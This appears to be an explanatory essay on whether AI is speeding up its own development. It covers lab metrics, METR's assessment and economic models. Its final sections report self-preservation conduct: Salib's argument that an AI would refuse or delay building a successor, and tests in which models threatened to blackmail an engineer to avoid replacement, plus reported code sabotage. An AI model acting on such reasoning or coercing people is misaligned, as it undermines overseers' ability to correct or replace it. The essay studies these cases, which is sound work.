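AI may also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that model development needs. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. In their example, training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up:

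1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When AI can improve only one of two processes, the other limits overall efficiency. If each process uses 50 units of computing, the total is 100. Making the improvable process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55. Even if that process needed no computing, the total would be 50, so overall efficiency would only double.

The spurt would be much larger if AI could improve the process that uses more resources. If that process used 99 of the 100 units, perfecting it would make training a hundred times as efficient. A spurt that large could bring years of progress in a short time and still end.

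Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where they take many, such as inventing a new architecture. Past progress came largely from the second kind of work. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. An AI that excelled at small refinements but never found another advance as large as the Transformer might therefore run out of useful work quickly.

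An experiment by METR shows how AI agents might run out of improvements to find. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. The agents' result came from a single run on one small model, so it only hints at how they would do in a frontier laboratory. A more capable agent might also find improvements that this one missed, and progress would then speed up again.

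### Feedback through hardware and money

More chips would ease several of these shortages, and AI can help engineers design better chips and help factories make more of them. It can also earn money for AI companies to spend on chips, data and staff.

The chip technology and chip production loops are slower than the software loop but may be better at sustaining an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because a better algorithm requires a new idea, whereas a second chip factory can largely copy the first.

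The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a simplified version for AI, in which growth accelerates if three contributions add up to more than 1. The first comes from the software loop, the second from spending AI's earnings on training chips and data, and the third from spending them on experiments and on running AI researchers. With the figures that put the software loop at about 0.56, the two kinds of spending would need to contribute more than 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated whether the spending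 contributes that much.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research was fully automated and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was automated. The model reached a singularity within six years. This shows that a little automation in other sectors can make a large difference. But six years is not a forecast, because it depends on software research being fully automated and on a real economy sustaining the model's smooth growth.

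If experiments do have to grow with frontier training runs, the supply of chips would limit the pace of research even if AI labour became almost unlimited. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Extra revenue could raise that rate, but only after years of building factories, data centres and power supplies. The hardware loop would therefore limit the software loop, and progress would accelerate more slowly than it would through software alone.

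The money could run out too. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for much of their spending. Investors can fund chips long before AI revenue could cover them, but they can stop if they lose confidence. Even willing investors can't keep tripling their spending for long. Spending that started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year would exceed world output in less than five years, unless output grew much faster than it does now.

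Public opposition is already affecting the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years. Restrictions on releasing models would also weaken the economic loop, because a model that a company can't sell doesn't help pay for the chips its successor needs.

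## How much today's AI systems contribute to their successors

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun publishing figures on how much their models help build the next ones, and METR has examined Anthropic's internal data. These figures cover the code that AI writes, the tasks it completes, the research it leads, and the pace at which new models improve. Only a change in pace is directly relevant to the feedback loop, because a laboratory could hand nearly all its coding to AI and still wait almost as long as before for its next model.

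### How much of the code AI writes

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

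The 80 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures how much code people merge and not how good the code is.

Some of the extra code does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work, though, because without Claude nobody would have made them.

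Faster coding also speeds up only part of a project. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

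### Which tasks it can finish

Completed tasks are better evidence than lines of code, because an agent gets no credit for writing useless code. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks the company's engineers gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The rate also depends on what engineers choose to ask for, which may have changed over those months.

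In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Cawley's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026). The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

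That definition doesn't require the system to succeed reliably or alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful runs by OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the agents were finishing, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. Help Net Security's September figure covers only successful runs, while the November figures cover all runs, so comparing them doesn't show whether the agents improved in between.

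The agents' results also varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of finished models. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. The November success rates are more recent, but they cover only one month, so they can't show whether the agents are improving.

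Most research projects need many such tasks. If a project needs five tasks of four to eight hours, and an agent has a 35 per cent chance of finishing each one without help, it will finish all five that way about once in 190 attempts. But it would finish one or two of the five on its own on average, so one person could still run more projects than before. At these success rates, AI can change how researchers spend their days without replacing them.

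AI does much better when a computer can score its progress. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3×. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52×. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading that number as a speedup of real training. The test gives Claude the goal and a way to measure success, while a research team has to find both itself.

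### How much of the research it leads

In an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. One project can't show how often agents would succeed, and Anthropic says that Claude's judgement still falls well short in choosing goals.

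Anthropic measures AI's role in research with an index it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

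Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. "Led" has a narrower meaning than usual here, because a person still gives Claude the task and watches over it.

Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The sharp rise may also overstate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

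The 26 per cent can't account for a large speedup by itself. If that part of the work took people no time and they did the rest at their old speed, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and AI do together.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in how much agents do, though they measure effort rather than leadership. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research agents put in less effort than people did in June, but by mid-August were putting in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher who used coding agents was spending over $600 a day on them at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

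An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a workday to this count, so effort can grow much faster than progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but by then researchers had more computing power as well as better agents. Agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

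### Whether AI has research judgement

High-level planning requires judgement. The best-known evidence that Claude is acquiring it comes from Anthropic's comparison of research decisions. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, but the details of the comparison make this result much less impressive than it sounds.

Anthropic found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons.

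Anthropic first tested the models on moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. If these rates held for Mythos Preview in all research decisions, people would have to choose poorly in over two-thirds of cases for it to do better than them more than half of the time.

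The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative because it compares models on the same decisions. A model can also spot some of the wrong turns experienced researchers take, which is useful because a researcher can ask for its opinion and ignore the bad suggestions. But the comparison covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen, and people also chose what to study in the April safety project.

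Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal without having any big ideas itself. The argument is strongest for the next few years, and weaker over longer periods if a few big ideas account for most of the gains in efficiency, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests.

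### What staff surveys and trials find

A more direct way to measure AI's contribution is to ask how much more researchers get done with it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift in their calculation from this poll. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

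According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people gave their answers little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR made a similar criticism earlier in the year in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

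METR's best-known study of how AI affects software developers' speed was a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Today's agents are far more capable than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown is no guide to their effect now. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more relevant, because better tools don't make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them. Workers also choose different tasks when AI makes some of them easier, which makes it even harder to compare work done with and without AI.

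Even if the 12-fold estimate were right, AI progress would speed up by less than 12 times. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, labour makes up a third of research effort and computing the rest. If the same split applies, making labour 12 times as productive would raise the total about 2.3-fold. The polls are therefore compatible with a much smaller change in the company's pace.

### Whether progress has sped up

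The best evidence so far on the pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

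METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

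METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It calls this number very uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If the pace doubled, an 80 per cent share means AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. At the two ends of METR's range, the same share would give about 1.2 and 2.6 times.

AI systems have contributed to their successors mostly by assisting people. METR found that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though it saw signs that they would soon matter more. The minor role of autonomous work is consistent with Anthropic's index, in which people and AI work together on most tasks.

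An estimate of 1.8 times is also consistent with what Anthropic reported a few weeks earlier. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

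Outsiders have limited ability to check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what was behind the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

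METR also lists reasons the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster at these than at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

### Why public scores look steadier

Epoch AI's public data seem to conflict with METR's finding, because the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI can only score models it has access to, and when METR published its report, Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in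 an otherwise steady trend.

The two measures also differ in that Epoch AI's tracks the best score from any company, while METR's tracks the progress of one company. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 14 points in a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up. Its score rises by 24 points, or 1.7 times as fast, even though the industry's pace hasn't changed. Catching up can be easier than leading, because a company can copy what others have found.

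No public evidence shows how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. METR had access to internal data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which counts against catching up as the main explanation. But an industry-wide acceleration should eventually appear in the public scores too. If Epoch AI's trend is still 14 points a year once the unreleased models or their successors are public, the acceleration METR estimated will look much less like the start of an intelligence explosion.

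Anthropic finished training the three models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The gaps of only a month or two could mean that the time between generations is very short, but the projects could also have overlapped and contributed little to one another.

### Why a doubled pace need not keep rising

Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that acceleration had become self-sustaining. AI may have moved Anthropic to a faster pace that will stay roughly constant, or the pace may keep rising with every new model. Either way, the first year would bring as much progress as two years at the old pace. Over three years, a pace that stayed at twice the old level would bring six years of progress, while one that doubled every year would bring 14.

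Telling them apart requires knowing how much more each new model adds to research than the last. Self-reported uplift suggests that the effect is growing, but it comes from the polls that METR trusts least. A doubled pace also does not show whether each ECI point now adds the roughly 15 per cent to research productivity that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires.

METR found no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis in this area, among others.

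The acceleration may have begun before Anthropic acknowledged it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration already under way.

### What researchers expect

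In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

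Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share can't be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants. Those who agreed to a long interview on the subject probably took it more seriously than those who didn't.

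Seventeen also expected companies to keep more of their systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that prediction, although a company may hold back a model for only a few months. During that time, public benchmark results will lag behind the abilities of the systems that are building the next generation.

Forecasts of when AI will take over the research depend heavily on what "take over" means. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement was about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. A month later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted him as saying this could happen "in the near future". OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for an automated researcher that works under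 human supervision, so OpenAI could meet it even if no AI system ever builds its successor without human involvement.

thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI doing the whole job, less than a year away. This assumes that the remaining work will yield as quickly as the work that AI has already taken over. Judgement and long projects have been the slowest to yield so far, so the assumption is doubtful.

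If METR's central estimate is right, however, some recent forecasts were much too cautious. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Errors like these would be a reason to give some weight to early dates even when the arguments for them are weak.

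### Which measurements would show the loop closing

Better data could narrow these disagreements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is not enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all the existing evidence comes from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could start collecting. Several concern human oversight. The table shows the measurements most relevant to the feedback loop.

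| Measurement | What to expect if AI is taking over the research | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability | It falls faster and faster | Larger training runs, or better data |
| AI working alone compared with people and AI together | AI alone does as well as the mixed teams | Tasks that happen to suit AI |
| How researchers spend their time | They spend less of it on research itself and more on directing and checking AI | A change in the company's priorities |
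| How the company uses its chips | More of them run AI researchers inside the company | Cheaper chips, or wasteful use of agents |
| Computing as a share of research spending | It rises relative to wages | Higher chip prices, or investors eager to pay for chips |
| Number of researchers | It falls while progress continues | Funding problems, or a change of strategy |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI proposes or settles which large training runs to start | Managers who follow poor advice |

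The number of researchers a company employs may be a misleading measure of how much AI contributes to its research until late in the process. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as AI does more, because the remaining human work limits how fast everything else can move. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs them. The share of spending that goes to computing is easier to interpret alongside the number of researchers, and companies already keep records of both.

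The company figures don't establish whether AI could do this research without people. Comparing AI working alone with teams of people and AI would test that. If people still improve the results, it matters how, because a person who catches one fatal mistake a month might be essential even though AI would account for nearly all of the recorded working time. If adding people makes no difference across many kinds of research, including choosing what to study, AI is close to being able to build its successors on its own.

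Faster gains in efficiency are the closest measure of what the feedback loop produces, but Chan and colleagues warn that they may come from bigger training runs. A laboratory could separate AI's contribution from the effect of larger runs by keeping its experiments and training runs the same size and tracking how much computing it needs to reach a fixed result.

None of the 14 measurements directly compares how much successive models help with research. A company could make this comparison by randomly assigning similar research teams its newest model or an older one and measuring how quickly they improve a training method. If the newer model helped, and a second comparison a few months later showed a larger gain per ECI point, each generation would be adding more than the one before. The drawback is that half of the teams would have to work with an outdated model. Simply asking teams how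 much faster they worked could be misleading, as it was in the 2025 trial of developers.

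## Whether developers and AI systems would want the replacement

The motivational obstacles that Chalmers expected could come from developers or from the AI systems. Developers have a reason to hesitate, because a successor takes customers from a model that already earns money.

### What a developer gains by replacing its own model

Suppose a company earns 100 from its current model and would earn 120 from a successor. Once its customers switch, the company loses the 100, so the successor adds only 20. A newcomer with no existing model would gain the full 120. If the successor costs 50 to build, only the newcomer has reason to build it.

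Economists call this the *replacement effect*. It comes from Kenneth Arrow's essay *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which compares a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a cost-cutting invention to a competitive industry. If the invention raises the monopolist's profit from P to P′, the monopolist gains P′ − P, while the outside inventor can earn up to P′. The inventor earns less than P′ if the old method can still compete, because that limits what the inventor can charge, but Arrow shows that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would.

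The replacement effect matters less for large improvements, because the newcomer's gain never exceeds the established company's by more than P. If the successor were worth 1,000 instead of 120, the newcomer would gain 1,000 and the established company 900, so both would almost certainly build it. A developer might therefore put off a minor upgrade but would have little reason to put off a system that could do most of its research.

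Arrow's monopolist also faces no rivals. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can end with their own inventions, closer to competition. Frontier AI is like this, since the typical leading model stays ahead for only about seven weeks. If a rival is going to release a better model anyway, a developer can't protect its existing profits by waiting.

Suppose that if the company waits, there is a probability q that a rival releases the successor first and takes all the customers. Waiting is then worth 100 × (1 − q) on average, and the gain from building the successor is:

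120 − 100 × (1 − q) = 20 + 100q

The company gains 20 if it has no rivals, 70 if there is a 50 per cent chance of losing the market, and 110 if the chance is 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, its incentive is almost as strong as the newcomer's.

*The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi 2007) considers the extreme case, in which research is perfectly competitive. A patent holder's own research then doesn't change how soon its product becomes obsolete, so it has no reason to hold back. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so one company's choice could still affect when current systems are replaced. A company with a long lead, or a group of companies that had agreed to wait, would have a reason to hold back to protect its existing products.

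The replacement effect also applies only to models that a company sells. A successor used only inside the company, like Anthropic's unreleased models, takes no customers from the current product. The company can therefore delay releasing it and still use it to build the next model.

Companies' stated plans suggest that the replacement effect isn't deterring them. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher is the clearest example. But such plans are weaker evidence of what the companies would do at the last step, because the automated researcher would still work under people, and ambitious targets can help attract investors.

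### Why an AI system might refuse

An AI system able to build its successor might have its own reasons to hesitate. Words such as "want" and "fear" can be misleading here, but the arguments only require the system to act as if it had goals, whether or not it has feelings about them.

The traditional view is that an AI system would want to improve itself. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to do so. For example, a chess-playing robot that makes its algorithms more efficient will play better chess from then on. But a change that accidentally altered a system's goals would also last, so a system that loves books might end up burning them. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes and to protect their goals. *Won't AIs fix their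 own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws the opposite conclusion from the same concern about goals. People fear AI more capable than themselves because it could have different goals and be hard to stop. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. His argument has three premises:

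1. The system has aims and acts to advance them.
2. A more capable successor with different aims would threaten those aims.
3. The system can't be sure of passing its aims on.

He concludes that the system has reason to refuse to build a successor, or to wait until it can do so safely.

Salib gives two reasons why copying a system's goal into its successor might fail to protect that goal. If the goal refers to the system itself, such as making as many paper clips as *it* can, a successor with a copy of that goal becomes a competitor. And a system may not have learned the goal that its developers wrote down. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys it could, though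 half were useless.

An AI system can learn a substitute for the goal its developers intended, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. A successor trained with the same reward might learn a different substitute. The original system couldn't simply copy its learned aims to the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

Salib and Omohundro both expect a system to protect its aims, but they disagree about how hard it would be to pass those aims on to a replacement. Omohundro imagined a system that could write its aims as a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes, and then guard that formula. Salib imagines a neural network whose aims are hidden even from itself.

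Salib also predicts that an AI system will learn to recognise the danger of a more capable successor before it can build one, and will be able to build one before it can *align* one (reliably give it the right aims). Recognising the danger is easy, since ordinary people can do it and GPT-4 could already explain the argument. Alignment is hard because there seem to be many more ways to make a capable system with the wrong aims than with the right ones. He therefore expects progress to level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it.

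So far, AI systems have shown no sign of the reluctance Salib predicts. Models that can explain the danger already do much of the work on their successors, even though nobody has solved alignment, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Salib could reply that people still decide whether to build each successor and that no current model could build one alone. His prediction will be easier to judge once AI systems make more of those decisions, but each premise can be examined separately until then.

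### Whether the premises hold

A language model may have no lasting aims to protect, since many of its aims come from instructions that change from one conversation to the next. It might write training code for its successor as readily as it writes code for a website. Salib's argument does not cover tools that are unaware of their own goals, but he warns that people could still use them to improve AI. The feedback loop could therefore run without any system wanting to improve itself.

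A system with lasting aims may approve of being replaced. If its only aim is to cure disease, a successor that shares the aim and cures more people would serve that aim better. Salib accepts that a system might welcome a perfectly aligned successor. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over.

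An AI system might also pass on its aims more easily than people can, because it can make exact copies of itself. Salib warns that the copies could compete with one another, and that large groups often act in ways their members don't intend, as corporations do. But a system that refused to train a new model could still help its developer run more copies of the existing one, and so speed up research a good deal without creating a system with new aims.

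AI systems may become better than people at alignment. The Claude agents' success in Anthropic's April 2026 safety project is limited evidence against Salib's view that alignment is about as hard for AI as for people.

A cautious system could also improve itself in small steps and undo any change that altered its aims. Salib responds that a system whose aims had changed would want to keep the new ones. A saved copy of the older version could check for such changes instead, but it would have to detect them in a system more capable than itself.

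Even if all three premises are true, uncertainty alone isn't a reason to refuse. Suppose a system can achieve 1 unit of what it wants without a successor, 10 with a successor that shares its aims, and nothing with one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance of shared aims is above 10 per cent. If that chance is now 50 per cent, building the successor is worth 5 units on average. If a year of research would raise the chance to 90 per cent, delaying is worth 9, minus whatever is lost by waiting. So Salib has a better argument for delay than for refusal.

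Delay makes less sense if someone else will build a more capable system anyway. Salib thinks AI systems may be better than people at agreeing to hold back, because they might be able to inspect one another's code and because only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. He suggests the situation may be like a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. But he recognises that people would probably keep building new models unless the AI systems stopped them. Several companies already train capable models and replace them within months, so any agreement among their models would constantly need new members.

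### Trusting a stronger reasoner

A system might try to settle the question by proving that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a problem with this approach.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but can find longer and cleverer proofs. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because predicting them all would require it to be as capable as the successor. So it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

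Since both systems use the same axioms, the first AI would be proving that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove that a statement is true if the system proves it only when the system can already prove the statement. The AI could therefore trust only those of its successor's conclusions that it could already prove itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner.

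The AI could trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but that successor would have to build an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

In their review of this work, *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares thought it unlikely that real systems would rely entirely on formal proofs. People often trust experts who have been right before, even when they can't follow the experts' reasoning, and an AI could judge its successor the same way. The formal work shows how hard it is to be certain about a successor, but a system that accepts some risk may not need certainty. However, a good record is better evidence of ability than of aims, because a successor with different aims could behave well while it was being tested.

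### Models told that they will be replaced

Experiments can show how current models respond to the prospect of replacement. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or try blackmail, and that in most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

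Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios for its study *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that a model could learn either that its replacement had different goals or that the company was changing direction. In many cases, the model acted to defend its original goal, as Salib's argument would predict.

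The settings were artificial, however, because Anthropic had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm. It said real deployments usually offer other options. An inbox that contains both a threat and the means to prevent it also makes blackmail look like the next step in the story. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a follow-up by Gomez in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 produced coercive messages even though nothing threatened them or their goals. Blackmail is therefore not clear evidence that a model is trying to preserve itself.

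Newer Claude models have stopped blackmailing in these tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores. But a model can score well because it was trained on very similar cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios like those in the tests, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Training on advice about difficult ethical questions worked equally well on the tests with a twenty-eighth of the data, and Anthropic expects its effects to carry over to more situations.

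Other researchers have found that the original scenarios are no longer very informative. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and another on corporate espionage, the models mostly refused to do harm, and the paper calls for harder, less public tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code.

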